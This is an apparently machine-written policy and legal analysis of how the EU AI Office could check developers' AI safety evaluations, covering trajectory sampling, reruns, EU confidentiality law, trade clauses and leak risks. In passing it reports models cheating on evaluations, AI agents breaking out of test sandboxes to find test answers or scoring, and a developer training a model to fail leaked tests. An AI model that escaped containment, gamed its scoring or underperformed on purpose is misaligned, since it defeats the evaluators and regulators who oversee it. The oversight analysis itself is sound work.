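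Extra computing raises some scores much more than others, so a regulator can't correct for it by adding the same few points to every score. AISI thinks it helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by trying an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger computing budgets raised scores on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, but did little for agents on a defensive cybersecurity test. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a limit that was more than enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

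McFadyen and colleagues have a simple way to see whether a test stopped too early. Let S(B) be the percentage of attempts that succeed within B tokens. The rate of improvement at the limit is then

g = [S(B) − S(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They describe anything below 1 as weak remaining growth. Suppose that the developer in the cyber example stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens and reported 15%, but that 13.5% of the attempts had already succeeded by 5 million. That makes g about 5, so the score was still climbing when the test ended. If it kept climbing at that rate, a limit of 50 million would produce about 18.5%. In the institute's own cyber tasks, all ten models were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens.

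The AI Office could ask for those two percentages without seeing the tasks. If it had the trajectories, it could also work out the score at any smaller budget by counting the attempts that had succeeded by that point. *Beyond Success Rate* uses this method. The Office could find the score at a larger budget only through new runs, which require the harness, the tasks and the model.

Fine-tuning results are harder to check from files. In the gpt-oss case, readers of a brief note that the model had refused would have known not to trust the score of 0, but not how much knowledge the refusals concealed. To find out, a regulator with every question and the released model would still have had to retrain the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and they used OpenAI's best internal training methods. They shared only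 an outline of those methods and kept the retrained weights private. To check such a result, the AI Office would probably need access to the retrained model as well as the five parts of the package.

Developers differ greatly in how much of this they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers also shows what the better reports contain. Google DeepMind reported making 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and comparing 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours in its tests of AI research. Anthropic described how it adjusted token limits and summarised long sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those models date from 2025, and newer reports may contain more, but in March 2026 AISI still found that evaluators did not consistently report their limits on tokens, time or cost.

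*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) also found wide variation in reports on chemical and biological tests. It suggests that a third party could vouch for elicitation too sensitive to describe in public. McCaslin and colleagues would require at least a list of the methods used in each test, with an outline of the scaffold, the tools and any fine-tuning. This list would not prove that the developer had tried hard enough, but an expert could notice if an obvious technique was missing.

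### How many trajectories a regulator needs

How much the AI Office can learn from the Code's minimum of five random samples depends on how common the faults are. If a share p of the trajectories contain a fault, the formula behind pass@k also gives the chance that n random samples include at least one of them:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of trajectories with a fault | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
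|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 2% | 10% | 149 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |

With the minimum of five trajectories, the AI Office would more often than not miss a fault that affected a tenth of all attempts, or 200 trajectories in the cyber example. With 29 it would probably catch the fault, and one official could read that many, at least if some were short.

The formula assumes that the sample is random. Under the Code, the developer draws the sample, and a dishonest developer could keep drawing samples until it got one it liked. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of all 2,000 attempts and choosing the numbers itself. The list would have to be complete, which is hard to confirm from outside.

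It also assumes that readers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only a share d of the faults, p in the formula becomes p × d. If 10% of trajectories contain a fault and readers notice half of those faults, the AI Office needs 59 samples instead of 29. FrontierMath suggests that d can be much lower. If the 42% error rate had already applied when reviewers found errors in 5% of the problems, they were noticing about one error in eight. The fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness affected every attempt, but readers who saw only the attempts blamed the model, and reading more attempts would not have revealed the fault.

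The formula also works poorly for rare events. If the model broke out of the test network in one of the 2,000 attempts, five samples would have a 0.25% chance of including that attempt. The AI Office would have to read 1,900 trajectories to have a 95% chance of finding it. The developer must also add any trajectory that matters to a risk, but this helps only if the developer has noticed the event.

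A more targeted sample would often be better. If 40 of the 300 successes came from cheating, the AI Office would need about 149 random trajectories from the whole evaluation to be 95% sure of seeing an example of cheating. It would need only 21 if it could draw them from the successes. The Code refers to random samples from each evaluation, so it is doubtful whether the AI Office can insist on a targeted sample.

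These figures help clarify the Code's phrase "adequate amounts". A few dozen trajectories may well be adequate for a regulator that wants to know whether a common fault exists, and so may a few dozen tasks. If 20 of the 200 tasks were faulty, a random sample of 27 would include at least one faulty task 95% of the time.

Confirming the score requires far more material. Suppose the AI Office receives a working harness and 20 random tasks from the full set of 200, and runs each task ten times. If the model always solves 30 of the 200 tasks and never solves the rest, its score on the sample could easily be anywhere from 0% to 30%, depending on which tasks the AI Office received. If it solves 150 of the 200 tasks one time in five and never solves the other 50, its score on the sample should usually fall between 9% and 21%. Both ranges are too wide to confirm a score of 15%, but the partial run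 would show that the harness works and that the developer described it correctly.

### What a rerun can't settle

A regulator with the whole package may still be unable to reproduce a result, perhaps most often because developers keep changing their models. McFadyen and colleagues mention that Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Mythos Preview to test. The newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks from start to finish. An official who used it to check a result for the older version might wrongly conclude that the earlier testers had done poor work. The published scores for gpt-oss have a milder form of the same problem. Wallace and colleagues tested a version from shortly before release, and warn that their scores are not exactly comparable with those for the final model.

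Models also behave differently from one run to the next, but this matters less in a large test. If the model in the cyber example solves 150 tasks one time in five, two complete runs of 2,000 attempts should usually differ by no more than about two percentage points. A difference of five points would need another explanation. Results from small tests are much less stable. McFadyen and colleagues used 12 FrontierMath problems, so each problem accounted for more than eight percentage points of the score. AISI and Irregular also caution that they ran too few attempts in their cyber study to estimate true success rates precisely.

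A regulator can afford the computing costs. In the study by AISI and Irregular, an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, 2,000 attempts would cost about $20,000. ARC Prize paid between about $17,000 and $50,000 for each of its runs of Astra. Prices for other models may differ, and a regulator would have to pay for each scaffold it tried.

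Expert time is probably scarcer. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, six engineers examined each task. Doing the same for the 200 cyber tasks would take 1,200 reviews. AI agents can do some of this work, but in the audit of SWE-bench Pro they found fewer problems than the engineers did.

Some results depend on human participants, so a regulator cannot reproduce them from records alone. ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public who had played the games under controlled conditions. An official could recalculate the players' results from the records, but would have to recruit new players to repeat the experiment. Trials of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work are even harder to repeat, because they need participants, laboratory space and continued access to a model that the developer may have withdrawn. For such trials, a regulator would do better to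 examine the plan, the raw results and the reasons anyone dropped out, or to send an observer to the trial.

A rerun can also reproduce a mistake. Anyone who ran the old FrontierMath problems with Epoch's code would have got much the same score as Epoch, including the errors. The Code's definition of reproducibility requires consistent results, but these can still be wrong. Officials therefore need to be able to change the test as well as repeat it, whether on their own computers or remotely on the developer's.

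### Whether regulators should run their own tests instead

Because so much can go wrong with a developer's test, a regulator may find it simpler to write its own instead. AISI largely does this, and Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission a similar option. The regulator would then know the tasks and harness thoroughly, and the developer would have fewer secrets to hand over.

A regulator's own test works well when it shows the model to be more dangerous than the developer reported. If the developer reports that its model can't break into a certain kind of network, and officials watch it do so, they can see the report is wrong and hardly need to know why the developer's test missed it. A lower score is much less informative. It may mean that the model is weak, or that the officials used a poor scaffold, set the token limit too low or wrote faulty tasks. ARC Prize designed its Standard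 harness to treat all companies fairly. With that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about a third of what it achieved on the public games with OpenAI's preferred settings. A regulator's general-purpose harness could easily understate a model's abilities in the same way.

Outside evaluators often depend on the developer's help. For the tests of Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the Codex harness, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a "railfree" version of the model. METR still could not get a reliable estimate of Sol's time horizon. It relied partly on test scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review its post, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator would be in a stronger legal position but would face the same technical problems.

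An outside test also can't explain why its result differs from the developer's. When Epoch's FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's models differed from the company's own, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* could only list possible reasons. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, or the scores might have differed because OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch a set of 290. Epoch could probably have identified the reason if it had seen OpenAI's harness, token limits and list of problems.

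The AI Office could run its own cyber tasks first, and demand the developer's harness and trajectories only if the two sets of results were hard to reconcile. Such a disagreement could serve as the specific reason that Article 91 requires. Most developers would then not have to hand over everything, but by the time officials ask for the material, a developer may have rewritten the harness and withdrawn the model. The file that signatories must keep for ten years contains descriptions rather than material that officials can run.

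## Whether the law keeps the material confidential

If a developer sends its 200 cyber tasks to the AI Office, officials must keep them secret, but others could still lawfully get them in two ways. Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for documents it holds, and a company that faces a fine can see the evidence against it. The second route is probably the greater risk for developers, because experts hired by an accused competitor may read files that a journalist would not get.

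### What officials must keep to themselves

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. This duty is meant to protect business secrets (including source code), investigations, public and national security, and legal proceedings. The European Commission's *Recital 167* explains that confidentiality helps EU and national authorities to trust one another and work together. Articles 53 and 55 extend the same protection to anything that providers of general-purpose models hand over.

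Article 78 covers nearly everything in the cyber evaluation. The harness and the elicitation techniques are business secrets if the developer has kept them private, and tasks that rely on unpatched flaws in hospital software are a matter of public security. It doesn't mention the value of keeping a test unseen. A company can usually call its unpublished tasks business secrets, but a non-profit evaluator may find it harder to show that its tasks have commercial value.

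Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. This duty to delete may conflict with full transfer, whose supporters want the AI Office to keep the 200 tasks and try them on next year's model. A developer could argue that the Office obtained the tasks to check one score and has now checked it. The Office could reply that its purpose was ongoing supervision of the company, or that it may need the tasks as evidence until the five-year limit on fines runs out. The argument about fines seems stronger, but it only justifies archiving the tasks, not using them on new models.

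Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union binds EU officials personally, even after they leave their jobs. They may not disclose information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies. EU courts have held that information qualifies if only a few people know it, disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection. The Court of Justice has also held that information at least five years old normally stops being secret, unless the company shows that it is still essential to its commercial position. That rule would do little harm to the owner of a scaffold, which will probably be obsolete by then, but a recipe for enhancing a virus will be just as dangerous after five years, so officials would have to keep it secret on public security grounds.

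The Commission may share confidential material with national authorities and with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. A developer that gives its harness to the AI Office therefore can't assume the harness will stay within the Commission, although every lawful recipient must protect it.

Some critics think Article 78 protects companies too well. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that regulators must meet an undefined test of strict necessity, while companies can often block access merely by asserting confidentiality. The complaint about strict necessity still has some force, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make companies in its cases justify their confidentiality claims under the rules on access to its files.

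### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, EU residents and companies based in the EU a right to see documents that EU institutions hold. Applicants don't have to give a reason, so a competitor's European subsidiary can request a developer's scaffold on the same terms as a journalist.

The Commission must refuse a request if disclosure would undermine public security, even if there is a strong public interest in release. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. Tasks that exploit unrepaired flaws in hospital software should therefore stay secret, but a scaffold could in theory be released in the public interest.

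If the Commission isn't sure whether it can release a company's document, it asks the company. Under the Commission's rules for handling requests (European Commission, 2024), the company has at least five working days to answer. If officials decide to release the document over its objection, they must wait another ten working days so that the company can go to court. A developer would therefore have some warning before its harness became public.

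The right of access covers only documents that the Commission holds. Its rules define these as documents that it has registered, or that people created in its own software and stored on its devices or cloud service. If officials ran the 200 tasks on the developer's machines and took no copies, the Commission would arguably hold only their notes, which is an advantage of inspecting material without transferring it. The Commission also refuses requests that would require it to compile a new document, so a journalist who asked for a list of every test in which a model had cheated would probably get nothing unless an official had already made that list.

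### Competition files and clinical reports

Officials normally have to examine each document separately and release what they can. In some fields, though, the courts let the Commission presume that a whole file is confidential. The Court of Justice accepted this for State aid cases in 2010 and for mergers in 2012. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* explains that in all these fields, outsiders have no right to see the file and the Commission has a duty of confidentiality. A public right to read the same file would defeat those rules.

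The Court took a different approach to medicines in January 2020. PTC Therapeutics had tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report on a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. MSD Animal Health had tried to block the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. Both companies argued that the agency should have presumed the reports confidential. The Court held that the agency did not have to presume confidentiality and could examine the reports one by one. The companies had to show which passages would harm them if released, and how, and they had failed to do so. In 2018 the EU's General Court, which hears such cases first, had gone further and found that no general presumption covered this kind of report.

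If evaluation files are treated like merger files, an applicant has to show an overriding public interest in disclosing documents they have never seen, whereas if the files are treated like clinical reports, the developer has to justify each redaction in its Model Report.

Under the Commission's 2024 rules, documents are presumed confidential in competition cases, in procedures under the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, which regulate large online companies, and in "comparable administrative procedures". The AI Act isn't on the list, but the Commission will probably argue that an AI Act case is comparable. In both kinds of case, it can impose fines, it must keep companies' secrets, and only the accused company has a right to see the file.

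Privacy International objects in *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* that no court had recognised a presumption for either of the digital laws when the Commission wrote its list. Two challenges to the rules are before the General Court. In a separate case, a lawyer for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, asked the Commission for internal notes on whether to regulate the company under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission refused, partly because it considered that procedure similar to a competition investigation. The General Court rejected the lawyer's complaint that the Commission had not given adequate reasons in *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)* (2026). On that complaint, the court assessed how well the Commission had explained the comparison, which is easier to defend than the comparison itself.

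The closest case to a request for a Model Report is a dispute over a risk report from the social network X. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year and report to the Commission. In September 2023 a journalist asked the Commission for X's first report. The Commission refused in November, citing the need to protect X's commercial interests. A month later it opened an investigation into X, and in June 2024 it refused again, citing the need to protect the investigation as well. The journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU institutions.

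The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found that the Commission was wrong to presume the whole report confidential. She noted that the law requires platforms to publish these reports with redactions, so a platform can't expect a whole report to stay secret. The Commission replied that it could not judge for itself what was commercially sensitive, and that wanting to scrutinise X was a private interest. The Ombudsman rejected both arguments, but she cannot make the Commission release anything. X had published a redacted version in November 2024, 14 months after the request, and the journalist thought it left out key parts.

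Her best argument would be much weaker for a Model Report, because neither the AI Act nor the Code requires a developer to publish one in full. Her other arguments would still apply. The public has at least as strong an interest in whether a model can help someone attack a hospital as in how a social network handles disinformation. And the Commission can hardly supervise developers if it can't tell business secrets from other information.

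Recent judgments leave the question open. In May 2026 the General Court upheld a presumption of confidentiality for an ongoing insurance investigation, according to MLex's *Novis Insurance loses appeal against EU Commission over documents access* (2026). So courts will extend the presumption beyond competition law to protect an investigation. Eccles and Brzeziński's *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* (2026) reports that in March the same court ruled that the Commission should have given the environmental group ClientEarth documents about a pesticide's approval. Even in medicines, companies sometimes keep data confidential. Chambers' *Technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed on request* describes a judgment that protected technical data on BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, although an appeal is pending.

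Whether a document stays confidential will most likely depend on how the Commission got it. Files from formal proceedings against a developer closely resemble competition files. A routine Model Report is more like a clinical report, because the company submits it to show that its product is safe enough to sell and nobody has accused it of anything. The comparison with clinical reports is imperfect, since the medicines agency assesses each drug before it can go on sale, while the AI Office doesn't approve models. The X case also shows that a routine report can become part of an investigation while someone is waiting for a decision on a request to see it. No EU court appears to have ruled on a request for an AI Act file.

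A journalist who won the right to an individual examination would still get only part of the cyber package. The Commission would probably release some of the written method and perhaps the scores by type of task. It would black out the scaffold, the solutions and any real flaws. Officials would have to read 2,000 trajectories to decide what else they could release, and the Commission's rules let them narrow a request that would take an unreasonable amount of work.

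### What an accused company can see

A company that may be fined needs to know the evidence against it. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, which set out what it thinks the company did wrong. The company then receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out.

Under Article 8, the company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally get all the documents on the file without redactions. They can't be employees of the company, which must give the Commission their names in advance. They may not tell the company what they read or use it for anything except the case and related proceedings. The Commission decides whether they read the documents electronically or at its offices.

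In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from outside experts if disclosure would harm the company that supplied it more than it would help the defence. It can provide only redacted copies if full access would cause disproportionate delay or work. The right of access does not cover internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel, although the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove its case.

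The rules on experts' later careers are fairly weak. The regulation doesn't forbid an expert to take a job with the accused company or a competitor. An expert who does so within three years of the end of the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. An engineer who has read a rival's scaffold would still be bound not to use it, but the rival would struggle to prove that the engineer had used it.

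The Commission already uses similar arrangements under the Digital Services Act, the law under which it fined X €120 million. MLex's *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules* reports that the decision gives a rare view of how the Commission's data rooms work.

### How a claim of secrecy can fail

Under Article 9 of the regulation, the Commission may ask companies and people whose documents are on the file to mark their business secrets, justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what they removed. If they don't, it may treat the material as not confidential. A developer that marks every page "confidential" and ignores the Commission's request could therefore lose protection even for pages that contain business secrets.

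The Commission may reject a confidentiality claim even if the owner has justified it, because it decides that the information isn't secret or that an overriding interest requires its disclosure. It must then give the owner a week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and disclose the information no sooner than a week after notifying the owner. A developer would therefore have very little time to ask a court to stop the disclosure.

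*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) connects the Act with a 2025 judgment on automated credit checks. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, and the firm that scored the customer claimed that its method was secret. The Court of Justice held that such a firm must show the allegedly secret information to an authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Article 9 similarly gives the final decision to the Commission, subject to court review, rather than to the company claiming the secret.

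People who volunteer documents for a case are less able to object to disclosure, because the regulation treats them as having agreed that the accused company may get access under Article 8. An outside evaluator with evidence against a developer should therefore think carefully before sending its private test questions along with its conclusions.

### An invented case with two developers

Suppose that Alder is the company that wrote the 200 cyber tasks. Last year it sent them to the AI Office with its harness to prove that its score of 15% was reproducible. The Commission now accuses Birch, a competitor, of testing its model badly. A non-profit evaluator volunteers a report on Birch's model that includes 30 unpublished test questions. The Commission adds all this material to its case file. In its preliminary findings, it cites the evaluator's report and uses two of Alder's trajectories as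 examples of competent testing.

| Document | Birch's own staff | Birch's outside lawyers and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's report and 30 questions | Redacted version | Everything |
| Alder's two cited trajectories | Redacted version | Everything |
| Alder's other trajectories, 200 tasks and harness | Nothing at first | Everything, unless the Commission makes an exception |
| Commission's internal notes | Nothing | Nothing |

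Both Alder and the evaluator can ask the Commission to redact their secrets before Birch's staff see the cited documents. The evaluator can argue about the redactions, but it can hardly object to Birch's experts seeing the questions, because it has already agreed to access under Article 8.

Alder's position is less clear. The rule about volunteers covers documents that the Commission obtained for the proceedings, and Alder sent its package a year earlier for a different reason. But Article 8 gives Birch's experts access to "all documents" on the file, however they got there. Alder's best hope is to argue that its package shouldn't be on the file at all, because Article 78 ties the storage of data to the purpose for which an authority obtained it, and the Commission obtained this data to check Alder. If that failed, Alder could ask for the exception, and it would have a good case for any task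 that relied on a real flaw.

Suppose one of Birch's experts finds that 20 of Alder's tasks are impossible as written. That would help Birch, because it suggests that Alder's test was not a model of good practice. The expert can't simply tell Birch's engineers. Birch's experts have a week from getting access to ask the Commission for a redacted version that Birch can read, or for permission to bring in more outside experts. The Commission will agree only if this is indispensable to the defence. A week is very little time to examine 200 tasks, so the experts might well find the faults after the deadline.

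The Commission could avoid most of this trouble by testing Birch's model itself and citing its own results. It could also study Alder's harness on Alder's machines without keeping a copy, but then it could not easily use the harness as evidence. The fear that a rival's lawyers will read the file, which CCIA Europe raised in the consultation, is therefore reasonable, but mainly for material that the Commission keeps and puts on another company's file.

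### Public records in the United States

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone else. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. The owner doesn't have to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The exemption has no public-interest override like the one in EU law. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can face criminal charges.

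A harness that a developer gave CAISI under a confidentiality agreement should therefore be fairly safe from a public request. CAISI's own trajectories are a harder case, because it produced them rather than obtaining them from the developer. CAISI could probably still remove any details that would reveal the developer's secrets.

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of material from the state's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of internal-use assessments, and reports from protected employees. This is simpler than the European approach, since nobody has to decide whether each sentence is a business secret, but it also keeps harmless sentences from the public. New York's general public-records law exempts trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially harm a company's competitive position. In Illinois, a member of the public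 who requested records from the state agency would probably get the auditor's conclusions at most.

American law thus protects filings at least as firmly as EU law does, and American filings contain less confidential material. A developer would lose much more if the EU released the developer's Model Report than if California released a summary the developer had carefully written.

### Source code clauses in trade agreements

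Some trade agreements restrict governments' power to demand source code from foreign companies. Governments wrote these clauses largely to stop other countries from making companies hand over their software as a condition of entering a market. Nearly all of the clauses make exceptions for regulators.

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, as signed, forbids the three countries from requiring access to software's source code as a condition for selling or using the software or a product that contains it. A regulator may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if it guards against unauthorised disclosure. The ban in the EU's trade agreement with Britain is broader because it isn't limited to conditions for market access. It has specific exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect people's safety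 online, and general exceptions for matters such as public security.

These clauses matter most for the harness, which is plainly source code, unlike test questions, trajectories and written methods. Even the harness may fall outside the North American clause, because the developer sells the model but keeps the harness for its own use. A British developer could invoke the agreement with the EU if the AI Office wanted its harness. The Office would answer that it was protecting the public from dangerous models, which seems a good answer if it had a particular doubt about a test. It would have a harder time defending a rule that every developer must deposit its harness before release. The clauses are therefore easier to reconcile with a duty to describe the harness on request than with a duty to hand it over in full.

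They give little direct help to the American companies that make many of the most capable models, because the EU and the United States do not appear to have a trade agreement with such a clause. But they may have influenced the AI Act before it became law. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, a press report, describes internal documents in which the Commission's trade department asked colleagues several times to change the draft. According to the report, a digital trade agreement led the Commission to restrict authorities' and outside auditors' access to source code. The law professor Kristina Irion obtained the documents through a freedom of information request.

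## How likely a leak is and what it would cost

Article 78 binds officials, experts and lawyers, but it doesn't prevent hacking. Hackers have taken confidential company files from regulators in Europe and the United States, and in 2026 the European Commission reported three attacks on its systems. Developers and their contractors have had security failures too. A leak is a real possibility whoever holds the evaluation package, but the harm would depend greatly on which part leaked.

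### Files stolen from regulators

The closest precedent is a theft from the European Medicines Agency, which judges companies' test results much as the AI Office does. In December 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that hackers had accessed documents about their COVID-19 vaccine on one of the agency's servers. *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency* (Kemp and Hennop, 2020) reports that the companies found no breach of their own systems.

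*Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack* (Oakes, 2021) reports that some of the documents were online by 12 January 2021. They reportedly included reviewers' comments, slides and screenshots of emails (Bitdefender). The EMA then found that the thieves had altered some of the emails before publishing them, "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines". The theft led to a criminal investigation, but the agency said its work was unaffected, and the EU had authorised two vaccines by early January.

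A thief could also edit a trajectory from the cyber evaluation, even a dull one, to make it seem that the developer had hidden a successful attack on a power company. The developer might then have to publish the original to prove otherwise.

In 2016 a hacker got into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies can send a trial filing to check that the system will accept the real one, and some had included their actual, unpublished earnings. The SEC detected the intrusion that year but did not discover until August 2017 that traders may have used the stolen information, the ABA Banking Journal reports. In January 2019 the SEC charged nine defendants, alleging that traders used the stolen figures before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million (SEC, 2019).

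Those companies could have tested the system with invented figures. Similarly, a developer could send its harness with a few dummy tasks if the AI Office only wants to know whether the code works.

A longer intrusion affected the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Hackers took over an administrator account and read the emails of about 103 officials for more than a year, Fortune (2025) reports. The OCC said the hackers had access to 150,000 emails, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft noticed unusual activity in February 2025 and told the agency.

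In a letter to bank chief executives that April, the OCC (2025) confirmed that the emails contained supervisory information from banks. The agency was still checking whether any of that information had appeared on the dark web. It had reset its passwords, tightened its email settings and increased its oversight of the contractor that managed the system. It had also ordered reviews of the separate systems that banks use to send it files. In a press release, its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" (OCC, 2025).

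JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then cut back their electronic sharing with the OCC, according to BeyondMachines, and The Paypers reports that Bank of America switched to channels it considered safer. A leak at the AI Office could likewise make developers less cooperative. The office could still make formal requests, but developers would have a better reason to contest them. The case also suggests that a secure system for receiving files is not enough if officials then discuss the contents by email.

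### The European Commission's own record

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission's security matters most here. In January 2026, the team that manages the Commission's mobile devices detected an attack that may have exposed some staff contact details. The Commission contained it within nine hours, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Discloses January Cyberattack That Exposed Some Staff Data* (2026).

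In March, attackers stole the key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts. They got it through Trivy, a security program that the Commission had installed as a normal update after hackers tampered with it. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for EU institutions, reports that the attackers had the key for five days before the first alerts. They took about 340 gigabytes of data, uncompressed, from a service that hosts websites for the Commission and other EU bodies. An extortion group published the data on 28 March. It included names, email addresses and tens of thousands of mostly automated emails. The key could have opened other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had used it to do so.

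The Commission detected the third, longer attack on 22 October and later confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools. The attack disrupted several internal applications for about ten days, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). It mainly targeted staff systems for pay, leave and health insurance, which TechCentral.ie's *Hunt for European Commission HR systems hackers continues* describes as isolated from the Commission's main document servers.

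On 23 November the Commission also warned users of its EU Academy website that their names and email addresses had leaked. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say whether the attack was under control. According to Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026), the Commission suspects a China-backed group. Antena 3's *Sistemele Comisiei Europene au picat* reports that an internal notice still described the attack as ongoing in early December.

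None of these accounts mentions stolen AI Office files. A website host and a payroll system differ from a store built for hazardous material, so the attacks are weak evidence of how well the AI Office protects evaluation packages. The Commission has said little about that protection. When a journalist asked in May how it would secure access to advanced models, a spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details, according to The Decoder.

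### Failures at developers and their contractors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both failed to contain their models during tests. The OpenAI test that ended in the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. An OpenAI agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages to its test environment. Anthropic found the three break-ins by its Claude models when it checked more than 140,000 of its test runs. A configuration mistake had left the supposedly sealed test environments connected to the internet.

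These were failures to contain a model rather than thefts of documents, but they happened in the environments where developers run their evaluations. Hardwareluxx reports that OpenAI's models were looking for the solution to their test. METR, which investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, the model under test was seeking part of the evaluation package, so whoever stores the answers may have to protect them from models as well as people.

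Developers have also lost confidential material. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees but not the public. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, along with a routine update.

Contractors add to the risk because they write many of the questions and tasks. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce material for AI developers, confirmed in spring 2026 that it had been breached through LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting software to AI models. Investigators linked the tampering with LiteLLM to the group that had tampered with Trivy, so within weeks the same campaign had exposed both a regulator and a supplier to the companies the regulator might supervise.

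### Why these cases give no rate

Counting the known thefts can't show whether regulators leak more or less often than developers, because nobody has counted the regulators that hold confidential files and have never lost any. Public bodies may also have to disclose breaches that a private company could keep quiet, as OpenAI did with one in 2023. And some thefts surely remain undiscovered, since the OCC's intruders went unnoticed for more than a year.

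Even a clean record is weak evidence that an agency's files are secure. An agency that has gone ten years without a theft could still have a yearly risk as high as 26%, because an agency with that risk would get through ten years unharmed about one time in 20. The AI Office has been receiving Model Reports for a much shorter time.

The comparison with developers also answers only part of the question, because a transfer leaves the developer with its own copy. Suppose that a developer has a 10% chance of losing the package in a given year, and the AI Office has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses it is

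1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%

In this example, the transfer to the AI Office raises the risk of a leak by 4.5 points, even though the Office is the safer holder. BSA is therefore right that each additional holder adds risk, though the numbers here are invented and the real increase might be tiny. The increase would be smaller if the same attack tended to hit both holders, as could happen with a tampered program that both use. But an office that keeps the packages of ten developers is a more attractive target than any one developer, and a single theft could expose all ten.

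### Leaked questions and answers

A leak of the 200 cyber tasks would cause contamination only if the tasks reached the internet or another developer's training data, which wouldn't happen if a spy kept them private. Thieves published material they stole from the EMA and from the Commission's cloud account, while the SEC's hackers passed theirs to a small group of traders.

There is strong evidence that models absorb published tests. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which also exposed the faulty tests, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that had memorized the original repair could name its function "get_annotation", even though the problem never mentioned that name. But these problems come from public software projects, so the audit doesn't show how quickly a stolen test would spread.

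Contamination usually inflates a model's score, which in a test of dangerous capabilities makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 40 of the 200 tasks leak and a later model solves all 40 from memory, but succeeds in only 15% of its attempts at the others. Its overall score would be 32%, more than twice what it should be.

False alarms would do harm because developers would soon start to dismiss high scores as memorisation, and the AI Office would struggle to prove them wrong. A dishonest developer could also train its model to fail another organisation's leaked tasks, and the low score would then hide a real danger.

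Canary strings, the unique markers that testers put in their files, prevent some of this, but only if developers look for them and every copy keeps them. A screenshot, a translation or a forum post about a task will probably lose the marker, and a thief can delete it. Mistakes also happen when the marker is in place. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, carried one, but OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of the collection had accidentally got into the training data.

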